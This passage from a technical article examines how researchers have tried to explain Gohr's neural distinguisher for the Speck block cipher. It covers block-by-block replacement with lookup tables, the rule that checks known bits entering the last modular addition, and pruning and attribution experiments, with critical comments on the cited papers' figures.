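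The network does not appear to have discovered a new kind of cryptanalysis. A difference table combined with an average over unknown key bits, both ordinary tools, does as well as the network or better. Benamira and colleagues concluded that such networks are "not really producing novel cryptanalysis attacks" but are good at extracting information from limited data.

The averaging distinguisher and the network also gave the same answer on 97.6% of individual pairs at five rounds and on 95.0% at six. But the network must reach its answers by a shorter computation. The averaging distinguisher tries 4,096 key guesses for each pair and looks up each result in a table with room for 67 million entries. The version of the network with one residual block performs only about 34 multiplications for every guess the distinguisher makes, and it has far fewer parameters than the table has entries.

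### Replacing the network block by block

In the second line of work, Benamira and colleagues tried to get closer to that route by looking for a readable substitute for each of the network's three parts: the first block, the residual blocks in the middle and the last block.

They first tried to replace the whole network with a simpler classifier, LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trained on a million ciphertext pairs, each given as 64 raw bits, it reached only 76.3% accuracy at five rounds, far below the difference table. Several other standard methods did about equally badly.

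LightGBM did much better when it replaced only the last block. It reached 91.5% with the 512 outputs of the residual blocks as input, and 92.4% with the 64 outputs of the last block's first layer. The complete network reached 92.9%. Most of the useful computation therefore happens before the final layers, although the 92.4% result still depends on the trained weights that produce those 64 numbers.

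The researchers examined the weights of the first block and found many of them in pairs of opposite sign, as an XOR requires. They then worked out the output of each of the 32 weighted sums for every possible column of four bits. Eight of the sums had no effect, and the other 24 amounted to short logical conditions on the bits. To check that this simplification had not distorted the result, they retrained the network with a function that limits the first block's output to 0 or 1. The accuracy stayed the same, and the logical conditions barely changed.

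They proposed that the first block in effect turns the four ciphertext halves into four XORs:

ΔL = C_l ⊕ C′_l

V₀ = C_l ⊕ C_r

V₁ = C′_l ⊕ C′_r

ΔV = V₀ ⊕ V₁

The first of these is the difference between the two left halves. V₀ and V₁ each compare the two halves of a single ciphertext, and ΔV is the difference between V₀ and V₁. When the researchers gave a new network these four words as its input, 25 of the 32 sums in its first block had no effect, so the input already seemed to provide most of what that block computes. The choice of words also makes sense given how the cipher works. ΔV adds no information to V₀ and V₁, so the four words contain 48 bits of information, the same 48 bits that Bao and colleagues later identified as usable.

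The middle of the network was the hardest part to replace. The researchers' hypothesis was that it works like a compressed probability table for the four words. A complete table is out of the question, so they used many small ones. For each small table, a bit-selection mask picks out a few of the input bits, and the table records how often each combination of those bits occurs among ten million real pairs. If a combination s of h bits makes up a share p(s) of the real pairs, the table converts this into the probability that a pair with those bits is real:

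P(real | s) = p(s) / (p(s) + 2⁻ʰ)

The formula treats all 2ʰ combinations as equally likely among random pairs. A combination three times as common among real pairs as among random pairs gets a probability of 3/4. With 16 selected bits there are at most 65,536 combinations, so ten million pairs are enough to estimate most of their frequencies well.

To choose the bits, the researchers rated them with six attribution methods applied to the trained network. Occlusion, for example, hides part of the input and measures how the output changes, while a saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each input. The researchers grouped real pairs by score, averaged each method's results over each group, and generally kept the 16 or 18 bits with the highest averages. Combining several methods, groups and ways of averaging gave them about 100 bit-selection masks from 5,000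 pairs.

They also repeated the process many times, ranked the bit-selection masks by how well they performed, and added the best 50. The finished replacement looks up a pair in about 150 tables and passes the resulting probabilities to LightGBM, which makes the decision:

| Rounds | Difference table | Replacement | Gohr's network | Replacement and network agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 97.5% |
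| 6 | 75.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 93.1% |

The true positive and true negative rates that the paper reports for the replacement conflict with these agreement figures. At five rounds, a true positive rate of 95.5% and a true negative rate of 89.1% would mean that the replacement accepts about 53% of all pairs. Gohr's network accepts about 47.5%, so the two would have to disagree on at least 5.7% of pairs, not 2.5%. If the two rates were swapped by mistake, the conflict disappears at both five and six rounds, but the paper would then be wrong to say that the replacement is better than the network at recognising real pairs.

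### Is this "full interpretability"?

The replacement is easier to interpret than the network in one respect. Each of the 150 numbers it passes to the decision trees is the probability that a pair is real given certain bits, whereas the 512 numbers inside the network have no such description.

The 97.5% agreement does not by itself show that the replacement explains why the network beats the difference table. At five rounds the network beats the table by only 1.8 percentage points, while the replacement disagrees with the network on 2.5% of pairs. A classifier could therefore agree with the network just as often and have no advantage over the table. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found this kind of failure in other tasks, where simple stand-ins closely matched a network's predictions but missed its gains over simpler models.

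One would also expect any two good distinguishers to agree often, because some real pairs look random, some random pairs look real, and both distinguishers will get many of these wrong. At five rounds, the replacement and the network are both wrong on 6.2% of pairs, which is most of the network's 7.1% error rate. Benamira and colleagues don't report how often the network agrees with the plain difference table, which would be a useful baseline.

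The accuracies are more informative. At five rounds, the replacement gains 1.2 points over the difference table, while the network gains 1.8. At six rounds, the gains are 2.1 and 3.0 points. The replacement therefore captures about two thirds of the network's advantage in both cases, which is a success for a method built from small tables but leaves about a third of the advantage unexplained.

Disagreement grows with the number of rounds, from 2.5% to 6.9% for the replacement and from 2.4% to 5.0% for the averaging distinguisher. Part of this growth is harmless, because at six rounds more pairs score close to 0.5, where a tiny change in the score reverses the answer. But agreement is still lowest where the signal is faint. The paper gives no results for the replacement on Speck at seven or eight rounds.

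Even if the replacement agreed perfectly with the network, the two might compute their answers differently. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether the parts of a readable replacement like this one correspond to causes inside the network. For Speck, researchers could change the internal activity that supposedly represents one of the table probabilities and see whether the score changes as the replacement predicts. Benamira and colleagues replaced whole blocks and measured the accuracy, which is a much coarser test. Their tables also have millions of cells in total, while the network has only about 100,000 parameters, so the network must store its information differently.

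The bit-selection masks came from the network, so the replacement is not an independent rediscovery of what the network learned. Anyone applying the method to a new cipher would first have to train a network on it. The researchers call this a minor limitation that doesn't affect how interpretable the result is. But the choice of bits is a large part of the explanation, and the method doesn't show why those bits are informative. The gap between the replacement and the network was slightly larger on the cipher Simon, which the researchers attributed to a lack of good bit-selection masks.

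The replacement's accuracy shows that the bits used in its tables are useful for telling real pairs from random ones, but not that the attribution methods used to choose them correctly identified the bits the network relies on. The researchers also ranked the bit-selection masks by performance and kept the best, so some of the accuracy is due to that selection, and the paper doesn't compare the masks with randomly chosen ones.

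Gerault, one of the paper's four authors, was more cautious in his talk in June 2021. He said of the differential-linear idea that "we still don't know what combinations of bits to look at", and he listed "Still a lot to uncover!" among the limits of the approach. Other researchers also considered the question open. Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) wrote that the specific features such networks use "remain unclear", and Bao and colleagues began their own investigation because the earlier work had not specified what form the extra information takes.

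## The second explanation: known values entering the last addition

Bao and colleagues presented their explanation at the ASIACRYPT conference in December 2023. They started from the finding by Benamira and colleagues that, for most common ciphertext differences, Gohr's five-round network accepts about 75% of random pairs with that difference.

If the network only added up many weak clues, it would probably accept far more pairs for some differences than for others. Instead, it accepts a steady three quarters of them, which suggests a rule based on two bits. Two bits have four possible combinations, and if one combination rules a pair out, 75% of random pairs remain. Bao and colleagues therefore looked in Speck's addition for two bits that could rule out an otherwise promising pair.

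### Which parts of the ciphertexts matter

The last round key cancels in seven XOR combinations of the four halves of a ciphertext pair. Two are the ordinary differences, C_l ⊕ C′_l and C_r ⊕ C′_r. Two combine the halves of a single ciphertext, two combine the left half of one ciphertext with the right half of the other, and the last combines all four halves.

To find out which of these matter, Bao and colleagues trained new networks on six-round pairs and hid some of the relations with blinding values. In one experiment, they XORed one random word into both left halves and another into both right halves. This preserves the differences but destroys the relation between the two halves of a ciphertext. In a second, they XORed one random word into C_l and C′_r and another into C_r and C′_l, which preserves only the crosswise relations and the XOR of all four halves. In a third, they gave the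 network only the XOR of all four halves.

| Information left to the network | Bits | Accuracy at six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ciphertext pairs | 48 usable | 79.1% |
| The two differences | 32 | 75.6% |
| The two crosswise XORs | 32 | 67.2% |
| The XOR of all four halves | 16 | 67.2% |

Given only the differences, the network is about as accurate as the six-round difference table, which scores 75.8%. (The paper's text calls this the five-round figure, but its results list it under six rounds.) The other 3.5 percentage points must come from the relation between the two halves of a ciphertext. This agrees with Gohr's blinding experiments.

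The last two rows show that this relation does not help in every combination. XORing the two crosswise values gives the XOR of all four halves, so the third network received everything the fourth did plus 16 more bits, but it did no better. Bao and colleagues concluded that a network can benefit from the relation between the halves only by combining it with the ordinary differences.

### The known input of the last addition

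The reason lies in the last round of Speck, which adds two 16-bit words, z = x + y. The word x is the left half of the block before this round, rotated by seven places, and y is the right half. As the second update formula shows, anyone can compute y from the ciphertext without the key:

y = (C_l ⊕ C_r) ⋙ 2

A ciphertext therefore reveals one of the two inputs of the last addition completely, while the round key hides the sum z and, with it, the other input x. For a pair of ciphertexts, the differences Δy and Δz are also known, the first because both values of y are known and the second because the key cancels:

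| Word | Its value | Its difference within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| x | unknown | unknown, but biased in real pairs |
| y | known | known |
| z | unknown | known |

The ciphertext difference contains the same information as Δy and Δz. A player with a difference table therefore uses both known differences and ignores the known value.

This value doesn't help on its own, because the previous round key has already been mixed into y, so y is equally likely to be any 16-bit word in both real and random pairs. The value of y is useful only because it affects which differences can get through the addition.

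### How a difference gets through an addition

The carry out of each position is the majority of three bits: a bit of x, a bit of y and the incoming carry. Each encryption in a pair performs the addition once, and any of the three bits may differ between the two encryptions.

If none of the three bits differs, the outgoing carry doesn't differ either. If all three differ, the majority reverses, so the outgoing carry always differs. In every other case, the result depends on the values of the bits.

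Suppose only the bit of x differs. If the bit of y and the incoming carry agree with each other, they form the majority both times, so the outgoing carry stays the same. Otherwise, the bit of x decides the majority, so the outgoing carry differs. If instead the bit of y and the incoming carry both differ while the bit of x does not, the outgoing carry differs only if the bit of y and the incoming carry agree with each other. Similar rules cover the remaining cases, with the three bits in other roles.

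A pair has a particular Δz only if the carries differ at certain positions and not at others. Each position where the result depends on the values therefore imposes one condition. Half of all possible values meet that condition, which is why Lipmaa and Moriai's rule has a factor of ½ for each such position.

That factor of ½ is an average. Someone who can see that a condition holds can replace ½ by 1, which doubles the probability of the difference. If they can see that it fails, they can replace ½ by 0, because a real pair could not have produced this difference. For random pairs, all differences remain equally likely whatever the value of y.

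Most of the conditions involve a bit of x, so they cannot be checked from the ciphertexts. The exception is a condition on the bit of y and the incoming carry. The bit of y is known, and the positions further to the right sometimes reveal the carry.

### A check on two adjacent bits

For example, suppose the two values of x differ only in the last bit and the two values of y differ in the last two bits, but the sums are equal. In binary, Δx ends in 01, Δy ends in 11, and Δz is 0.

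If x is odd, flipping its last bit lowers it by 1, so y has to rise by 1 to keep the sum the same. Flipping the last two bits of y does this only if they were 01, which becomes 10. If x is even, it rises by 1, so y has to fall by 1, which happens only if its last two bits go from 10 to 01. If y ends in 00 or 11, flipping both bits changes it by 3, and the sums cannot be equal. For instance, flipping these bits turns 1 + 1 into 0 + 2, which is still 2, but it turns 1 + 3 into 0 + 0, which changes the sum from 4 to 0.

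Lipmaa and Moriai's rule gives this combination of differences a probability of 1/4, because two positions count. If y is known, the probability is 1/2 when the last two bits of y differ and 0 when they are the same. A player who knows the three differences can therefore check the pair by comparing those two bits, without knowing anything about the value of x.

Two adjacent bits of y are enough because of how the carries work. At position 0, both input bits flip. At position 1, y differs and x does not, so the sums agree there only if the carry into position 1 also differs. When both input bits flip, the carry changes only if they were equal, since 0 + 0 gives no carry and 1 + 1 gives one. The input bits at position 0 must therefore be equal, which makes the carry the same as the last bit of y. At position 1, the bit of y and the carry both flip, but the carry out must not change, so the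 two must have been different. Since the carry equals the last bit of y, the last two bits of y must differ.

The same reasoning works at higher positions and for other combinations of differences. Bao and colleagues listed four kinds of check:

- At position 0, there is no incoming carry, so the last bit of y is enough.
- At position 1, the bit of y is enough if the last bit of y is 0, because position 0 then cannot produce a carry.
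- At higher positions, the check usually compares a bit of y with its right-hand neighbour.
- If the differences show that a carry has passed unchanged through one position, the check compares bits of y that are two places apart.

All of these checks depend on Δx, which the ciphertexts do not reveal, but differences from earlier rounds help predict it. By Speck's second update formula, Δy and the right half's difference two rounds before the end determine Δx. At five rounds, this earlier difference is the one after round 3, where Benamira and colleagues had found their strongest pattern. Bao and colleagues found that in real pairs, nine of its sixteen bits take their more common value over 80% of the time. A player can therefore predict much of Δx for a real pair and use y to check whether the prediction is compatible with the rest of the pair.

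### Where the 75% comes from

The check at position 1 fits the original clue. The most common difference among the network's confident pairs is 0x802a/d4a8. In the most likely case for this difference, only the bit of x differs at position 1, and the carry into position 2 must not differ. This requires the bit of y at position 1 to equal the incoming carry. If the last bit of y is 0, there is no carry, so the bit at position 1 must also be 0. If the last bit is 1, the carry depends on x, so the check excludes nothing. The rule excludes values of y that end in 10 and leaves the other three endings, which make up 75% of random pairs.

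Benamira and colleagues found that the network accepted only 38% of pairs with the difference 0x8626/caa4, and the rules also account for this exception. The check at position 1 applies in the same way, but the most likely Δx also allows a check at position 2, which requires the bits of y at positions 1 and 2 to be equal. Only three of the eight possible three-bit endings (000, 001 and 111) pass both checks, or 37.5%.

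This agreement is good evidence that the network is sensitive to these particular bits, because the acceptance rates come from Gohr's own network.

### Adding the rules to the difference table

Bao and colleagues then built a distinguisher from the difference table and the rules. It looks up the probability of the ciphertext difference, predicts Δx from its usual bits, and runs through the positions. Wherever a check applies and the relevant bits of Δx are predictable enough, the procedure doubles the probability or sets it to zero. They also built a slower version that makes full use of y. The table gives the accuracy of both:

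| Rounds | Difference table | Table with rules | Gohr's network | Full calculation with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.07% | 92.15% | 92.73% | 93.62% |
| 6 | 75.84% | 76.63% | 78.76% | 79.49% |
| 7 | 59.13% | 59.62% | 61.55% | 62.37% |
| 8 | 51.16% | 51.17% | 51.35% | 51.87% |

At five rounds, the simple rules provide about two thirds of the network's advantage over the difference table. Their share drops to about a quarter at six rounds and a fifth at seven, and at eight they have no measurable effect. The rules contribute less because Δx becomes harder to predict. At seven rounds, only one bit of the earlier difference takes its usual value more than 70% of the time, and at eight rounds no bit does so more than 55% of the time.

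The researchers also applied the rules to the network's scores, converting each score back into a probability and then doubling it or setting it to zero in the same way. Accuracy did not change at four rounds and fell slightly at five to seven. If the network had not been using the information in the rules, adding it should have helped, as it did with the difference table. Bao and colleagues took this as a sign that the network already uses the rules or something equivalent.

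The evidence is indirect, however. The rules rely on guesses about Δx, and a wrong guess can set the probability of a real pair to zero. Such errors could hide a small improvement, particularly at seven rounds, where the guesses are poor. The last column of the table also shows that the network does not use all the information y provides.

### The full calculation

The slower version does not commit itself to one guess for Δx. For each ciphertext pair, it goes through every Δx that is compatible with Δy, Δz and the value of y, and adds up the probabilities:

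P(Δy, Δz given y) = Σ P(Δx, Δy after r − 1 rounds) · P(Δz given Δx, Δy and y)

The sum runs over all values of Δx. The first factor comes from the difference table for one round fewer, and the second is the share of values of x for which the addition turns these input differences into Δz. The procedure classifies the pair as real if the total is greater than 2⁻³², the probability for a random pair.

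This distinguisher beats the network at every number of rounds from five to eight. At seven rounds, its entire gain over the difference table comes from rejecting more random pairs, as the network's does. It rejects 70.5% of random pairs, while the table rejects 64.0%, and both accept 54.3% of real pairs. The simple rules instead accept slightly more pairs of both kinds at seven rounds.

Its accuracies are within 0.07 percentage points of those Bao and colleagues obtained by averaging over all last round keys with a complete difference table, a method Benamira and colleagues had introduced with a sampled table. The results are so close because the two procedures compute the same sum in a different order. Since y is known, every guess of the last round key gives a value of z, and subtracting y gives a value of x. Trying all the keys therefore means trying every x once, and the second factor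 of the formula also averages over x. The version with y is slightly approximate because its tables cover only six bits at a time.

The first explanation showed that averaging over keys works as well as a network, and the second shows why. Averaging over keys uses y implicitly. The second explanation also depends on the biased differences of the earlier rounds, because without them Δx would be unpredictable and y would be useless.

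The sum also gives a good estimate of the best possible accuracy. If the inputs to every addition were random and independent of earlier rounds, the sum would be the exact probability of everything usable in a ciphertext pair, and no distinguisher that ignores the key schedule could do better. This assumption is not strictly true. In *Towards non-independence of modular additions in searching differential trails of ARX ciphers*, Qin and Wu (2022) note that most automatic search tools for such ciphers treat the additions as independent, and they develop methods for Speck that do not. The best possible accuracy at five rounds may therefore differ from 93.6%, but probably not by much.

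By this standard, Gohr's network obtains about 65% of the available gain over the difference table at five rounds, 80% at six and 75% at seven, but only about 25% at eight. No further source of information is needed to explain its accuracy.

The network's advantages are speed and lower memory use. The full calculation took three to four times as long as the network, and averaging over keys took about eleven times as long, even though the researchers wrote both in a faster programming language. Both methods also have to hold a complete difference table in memory, while the network needed only 28 megabytes.

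### Revealing more of the addition

If the network's advantage comes from known values around the last addition, revealing more of them should increase that advantage. Bao and colleagues tested this by leaving out the last XOR with the round key, so that the ciphertext reveals z as well as y. A network trained on this modified cipher was about as accurate as the difference table for one round fewer. At six rounds, accuracy would therefore rise from 79% to about 91%.

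This result fits the explanation but is only a weak test of it. Without the last key, anyone can calculate x = z − y and undo the whole round. A network that learned to do this would have an easier task, however it handles the ordinary cipher.

Bao and colleagues accidentally provided a more convincing test when they studied related-key distinguishers, in which the two plaintexts of a pair are encrypted under two different keys with a chosen difference. They compared two nine-round settings that were identical except for the difference in the last round key. One network reached 75.4% and the other 77.3%, although this change should not matter, because XORing a fixed, known word into all the ciphertext differences makes them no easier or harder to recognise. The second network also beat the full calculation with y, which scored 75.7% in both settings.

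To find out why, the researchers applied their conditions to the key schedule, which uses the same addition as the rounds. They had selected only keys whose round keys showed the required differences. In the second setting, these differences impose conditions on the values that force one bit of the last round key to be constant. Because a constant key bit doesn't hide the data it is combined with, the ciphertexts revealed one bit of z in addition to y.

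Two further experiments supported this explanation. In one, the researchers hid the exposed bit again by blinding the ciphertexts with a repeated word, and a network trained on the blinded pairs reached only 75.4% accuracy. In the other, they returned to the first setting, where their analysis showed that a different bit of the last round key took one value three quarters of the time. They restricted the data to keys with that value and retrained the network, and its accuracy rose almost to that of the better network. The explanation accounted for a result that had surprised the researchers, and they were able to use it to reproduce the effect by changing the data.

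The idea also applies to GIFT, a cipher without additions. GIFT gets its nonlinearity from small lookup tables called S-boxes. Each round XORs key bits into only half of the block, so a ciphertext reveals half of the values at the last layer of S-boxes. At six rounds, a network that received only differences reached 63.1%, and one that received complete ciphertexts reached 68.0%. GIFT's 64-bit blocks are too large for a complete difference table, so Bao and colleagues took a network trained on slightly less than six rounds and covered the missing part with small tables that take the known values into account. This combination reached 68.3%. It is weaker evidence than the result for Speck because it still relies mostly on a neural network. For Simon, Speck's sister cipher, the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about what a network can gain.

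### Why differential-linear properties are not enough

A short calculation shows why Bao and colleagues rejected the differential-linear idea as an explanation of the network's advantage over the difference table.

In its usual form, a differential-linear property is a bias in the XOR of some selected bits of the ciphertext difference. Anyone with the complete difference table can work this out without any new measurement, by adding up the probabilities of all the differences for which the selected bits XOR to 0:

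P(XOR of the selected bits is 0) = Σ p(δ), over every δ whose selected bits XOR to 0

The table therefore already contains every property of this kind. The look-up rule is the best one for a player who sees only differences, so no combination of such properties can do better.

To beat the table, a property has to include bits of an actual ciphertext. In 2021, Chen and Yu proposed an extended differential-linear table that includes such bits by selecting from each of the two ciphertexts separately. Bao and colleagues showed that their checks correspond to particular selections in this table. For example, the check on adjacent bits of y combines the three differences at one position with the difference of y one place to the right and the XOR of two neighbouring bits of y.

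The objection does not apply to the averaging distinguisher, which also uses the actual ciphertexts.

### Unspecifiable or only unspecified?

The explanation by Bao and colleagues suggests that people can put into words what the network found, which was open to doubt in 2019. The structure follows from how carries work, and its simplest case is a statement about the last two bits of a number.

Cryptographers had written down conditions of this kind before. In work on hash functions in 2012 and 2013, Leurent used constraints that relate neighbouring bits of a value. Bao and colleagues matched their checks on adjacent bits to his notation. *Differential Cryptanalysis in the Fixed-Key Model*, which Beyne and Rijmen presented at CRYPTO 2022, gives a more general theory. It extends the difference table with entries called quasidifferentials. Each entry describes how strongly a chosen XOR of value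 bits leans towards 0 or 1 among the pairs that follow a certain difference.

For the small example with Δx = 1, Δy = 3 and Δz = 0, the ordinary entry is the probability 1/4. The entry for the XOR of the last two bits of y, written y₀ and y₁, is −1/4, because these bits are different in every pair that follows the difference. Together, the two entries give the probability for any known y:

¼ − ¼ · (−1)^(y₀ ⊕ y₁)

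This is 1/2 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal, as before. (Bao and colleagues print 1 instead of 1/2 for the first case, but doubling 1/4 gives 1/2.)

One likely reason nobody had used these tools to build a better distinguisher for Speck is that they came from a field with different habits. Beyne and Rijmen point out that conditions on values work well for hash functions, which have no secret key, but are difficult to use for ciphers, because each added key makes the conditions depend on many unknown bits. People who analyse block ciphers therefore usually average over the values. Speck's last addition is an exception, because one of its inputs can be computed from the ciphertext. Averaging also caused problems elsewhere. When Beyne and Rijmen re-examined the best published attacks on Speck, they found that most of those they analysed work only for some keys.

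Designers of conventional attacks had overlooked the same information. One attack on Speck published in 2022 required listing the possible values of Δx for a given Δy and Δz, about 4,400 on average. Bao and colleagues found that knowing y reduces this to about 1,000. They wrote that their rules are "not difficult to derive with careful analysis" but rest on relations that are often overlooked in traditional distinguishers.

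All of this suggests that the structure could have been specified, but nobody had yet done so. The network still helped researchers find it, because its accuracy showed that the difference table was missing something and its 75% acceptance rate indicated where to look. Even so, getting from Gohr's result to the rules took four years.

The answer also depends on what counts as specifying the structure. The principle fits in a paragraph, but the short list of rules recovers only a fifth of the network's advantage at seven rounds. Recovering the rest requires summing over many possible differences, using a complete difference table for their probabilities. Neither explanation describes how Gohr's far smaller network approximates this sum. In the slides for their conference talk, Bao and colleagues distinguished explaining a model's performance, which they had done, from interpreting its "internal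 mechanics", which they listed as future work.

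## Pruning and attribution methods applied to the Speck network

Both explanations of the Speck network came from people who knew a lot about ciphers. General-purpose interpretability tools don't require that knowledge, because they treat a network's input as plain numbers. Several groups have tried such tools on Gohr's network or close copies of it, and their results can be checked against the second explanation.

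### How far the network shrinks

Pruning means removing parts of a network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. It explains nothing by itself, but a smaller network should be easier to explain. Băcuieți, Batina and Picek (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks Aiding Cryptanalysis*, trained Gohr's design with ten residual blocks and with one, and then pruned the smaller version heavily. These are their averages over five training runs, with the difference table for comparison:

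| | 5 rounds | 6 rounds | 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten residual blocks | 92.7% | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| One residual block | 92.7% | 78.3% | 60.8% |
| One block, heavily pruned | 91.5% | 77.0% | 59.6% |
| Difference table | 91.1% | 75.8% | 59.1% |

At seven rounds, the other nine residual blocks add only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. At eight rounds, the one-block and ten-block versions both scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, because Băcuieți and colleagues had used only the basic training method, which fails at eight rounds. Gerault and colleagues say in their survey that the two versions are about equally accurate at eight rounds too, but these scores don't show whether the extra blocks help there.

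They also tested Frankle and Carbin's "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well alone. To find the smaller network, researchers train the large one, delete the weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values before training, and train again. On average, neither the ten-block nor the one-block network lost accuracy with 90% of its weights deleted.

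The heavily pruned version in the table came from a different method, which removes whole units that output zero for most inputs. The pruned network keeps 25 of the 32 units in the first block, 11 and 7 of the 32 in the two layers of the residual block, and 18 and 28 of the 64 in the two layers of the last block. This leaves about 3,700 of the roughly 43,000 weights.

The one-block network beats the difference table by only 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, so losing about one point to pruning removed about three quarters of its advantage at five rounds, half at six and 70% at seven. Băcuieți and colleagues considered the loss small, but it removed much of what needed explaining. Still, 3,700 weights are few enough that someone could try to work out what each one does. Băcuieți and colleagues examined the network's input instead.

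### Autoencoders and LIME

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Băcuieți and colleagues hoped the compressed version would leave out noise and emphasize the useful features. Two of their three autoencoders rebuilt the ciphertext pairs with 99.9% accuracy. But when the pruned network received the compressed version instead of the pair, its accuracy at five rounds fell to 88% with the milder compression and 82% with the stronger one. The ten-block network still reached 92% with the milder compression, so the compressed version kept information that the pruned network couldn't use.

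There was little reason to expect an improvement. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct every bit, and in a random pair every bit is equally worth keeping. This training does not favour the faint regularities that distinguish real pairs from random ones.

The researchers then tried LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an attribution method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and records the network's score for each. It then fits a simple model to these scores, usually a weighted sum of the input bits, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. Each bit's weight in the fitted model measures its importance to the prediction.

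For the network's most confident predictions, LIME gave all 64 input bits insignificant weights, and these weights varied from pair to pair. Taken literally, this would mean that removing every input bit would hardly affect a network that is right 91.5% of the time. Băcuieți and colleagues suspected that a linear model could not describe the network and concluded that they needed a stronger method. For the time being, they treated all 64 bits as important.

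The suspicion is plausible because a weighted sum cannot express an XOR, and the useful information in a Speck ciphertext pair lies in XORs. If a score depends only on whether two random bits differ, the best-fitting sum gives both bits a weight of zero. A weighted sum fitted only to copies of the input with one bit changed would avoid this problem, but LIME also samples copies with more bits changed.

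### Randomising one bit at a time

Chen and Yu (2020) proposed a bit sensitivity test to find which ciphertext bits a distinguisher can do without, because this shortens the search for a key. Researchers later also used the test on the cipher SKINNY. In *Neural Aided Statistical Attack for Cryptanalysis*, Chen, Shen and Yu (2023) take a million pairs, XOR a random bit into one position of one ciphertext in each pair, and measure how far the network's accuracy drops. They repeat this for each of the 32 positions. The test can detect bits that matter only through their XOR with another bit, because flipping either bit changes the result.

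A second version XORs the same random bit into both ciphertexts, which amounts to Gohr's blinding experiment applied to one position at a time.

Chen and colleagues checked the results by training new networks on selected bits. At seven rounds, a network given 26 of the 32 positions reached 60.65% accuracy, compared with 60.67% for one given all 32. It lacked positions 0, 6 and 15 in each half, counted from the right. So 52 of the 64 input bits are enough for nearly the same accuracy, and LIME's failure is not evidence that all 64 matter. With only 16 positions, accuracy fell to 54.14%.

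Wang, Wang and Sun (2024), in *Investigating and Enhancing the Neural Distinguisher for Differential Cryptanalysis*, used a similar method called permutation importance. They shuffled the values of one bit among a million test pairs, first in one ciphertext of each pair and then in both, and measured the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over 20 repetitions. If accuracy dropped more when they shuffled the bit in both, they concluded that the bit contributes something besides its difference. At five rounds, bits 2, 3, 18 and 19 stood out.

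These bits are positions 2 and 3 in each half. The numbering apparently runs from the right, because the paper's truncated differentials agree with those of Benamira and colleagues only in that case. By Speck's second update formula, XORing the two halves at these positions gives the last two bits of y, the known input of the last addition. Bao and colleagues had used the same two bits to explain why the network accepts 75% of random pairs with a common difference.

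Wang and colleagues also tested a network that receives two ciphertext pairs at once. For this network, positions 4 and 20 joined the list. Together they give the third bit of y, which Bao and colleagues had needed to explain the exceptional 38%. Wang and colleagues do not make this connection and report only that certain bits in the left and right halves are related.

Redundancy can also hide an important bit in the network with two pairs, because the network can still use one pair when the bit is shuffled in the other. Every bit had an importance below 0.08 when shuffled in only the first pair, but some had a much higher importance when shuffled in both.

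Attention maps are another way to rank bits. An attention layer calculates how much weight to give each part of its input, and a map displays these weights. Gerault and colleagues report that Deng, Cao and Cheng (2023) added attention to a network for Speck and used such maps to see which ciphertext bits it weighted most. This network differs from Gohr's, so its weights are at best indirect evidence about his.

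### Repeating the first explanation's tests on differences

Benamira and colleagues showed that Gohr's network accepts nearly all pairs that follow certain truncated differentials in earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests on networks trained only on differences to see whether these networks would do the same, which the earlier work had not shown.

These networks behaved almost identically to Gohr's. At five rounds, the network accepted 98.4% of the real pairs that followed a similar 12-bit pattern after round 3, compared with 99.3% for Gohr's. Wang and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the pattern after two more rounds of encryption. It reached 95.9% from differences alone, while Benamira and colleagues had reached 96.6% from complete ciphertexts. Recognising the pattern therefore explains little of why Gohr's network beats the difference table, because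 a network that does not beat the table recognises the pattern nearly as well.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the blinding experiments of Gohr and of Bao and colleagues, and got consistent results. They also report that blinding only the two left halves, or only the two right halves, reduces accuracy to that of the difference-only networks.

They also report, less convincingly, that the difference-only network works on a different principle from the table, because its cut-off between likely and unlikely differences moves with the number of rounds. At seven rounds, they say, it accepts every difference with a probability above 2⁻³⁶, whereas the table's cut-off is always about 2⁻³². But the table's accuracy of 59.1% implies that at most a fifth of all differences can be rarer than 2⁻³⁶. A network that accepted all the others would therefore reject at most a fifth of random pairs, and theirs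 rejects about 64%. Perhaps they counted only the most likely routes to each difference, which would make the probabilities too low.

### Predicting each bit from the others

Hambitzer, Gerault and colleagues (2023), in *NNBits*, trained 64 copies of Gohr's one-block design on real six-round ciphertext pairs, each to predict one of the 64 bits from the other 63. The best copy was right 86.6% of the time, but the copies predicting ten of the 32 bits in the first ciphertext did no better than chance. The second ciphertext showed the same pattern.

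They then turned the 64 predictors into a distinguisher. For each pair, they recorded only which predictions were correct, and they trained a copy of Gohr's last block to classify the pair as real or random from this list. It was slightly less accurate than the one-block network: 92.2% versus 92.7% at five rounds, 78.1% versus 78.3% at six, and 60.1% versus 60.8% at seven.

Hambitzer and colleagues suggest that Gohr's network may in effect predict single bits and count how many predictions are correct. The result shows that this strategy would work, but not that the network uses it. Much of the original problem also remains, because each of the 64 predictors is a neural network of the same kind as the one they wanted to explain. A high score for a bit shows that it can be predicted from the other 63 bits, but not what in them predicts it.

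In another experiment, Hambitzer and colleagues did identify what their networks relied on. They flipped each of the 32 plaintext bits in turn and recorded the resulting ciphertext differences, 1,024 bits in all. After seven rounds, only two of these bits were still predictable, and both belonged to Gohr's input difference. They trained 500 networks to predict one of the two, hiding different bits from each network. The networks succeeded only when their input included the other predictable bit.

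Each of the two bits is 0 or 1 equally often, but they differ 54.4% of the time. They are at the same position in the two halves of the difference, so by Speck's second formula their XOR is a bit of the right half's difference one round earlier, and that bit is biased. This is a small example of the first explanation, and counting how often each bit is 1 would not have revealed it.

### What a score per bit leaves out

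Wang and colleagues' scores identified the right bits but not the rule. For the most common difference among the network's confident pairs, Bao and colleagues' rule excludes values of y that end in 10. Each of the last two bits of y is the XOR of two ciphertext bits, so the rule depends on four ciphertext bit positions.

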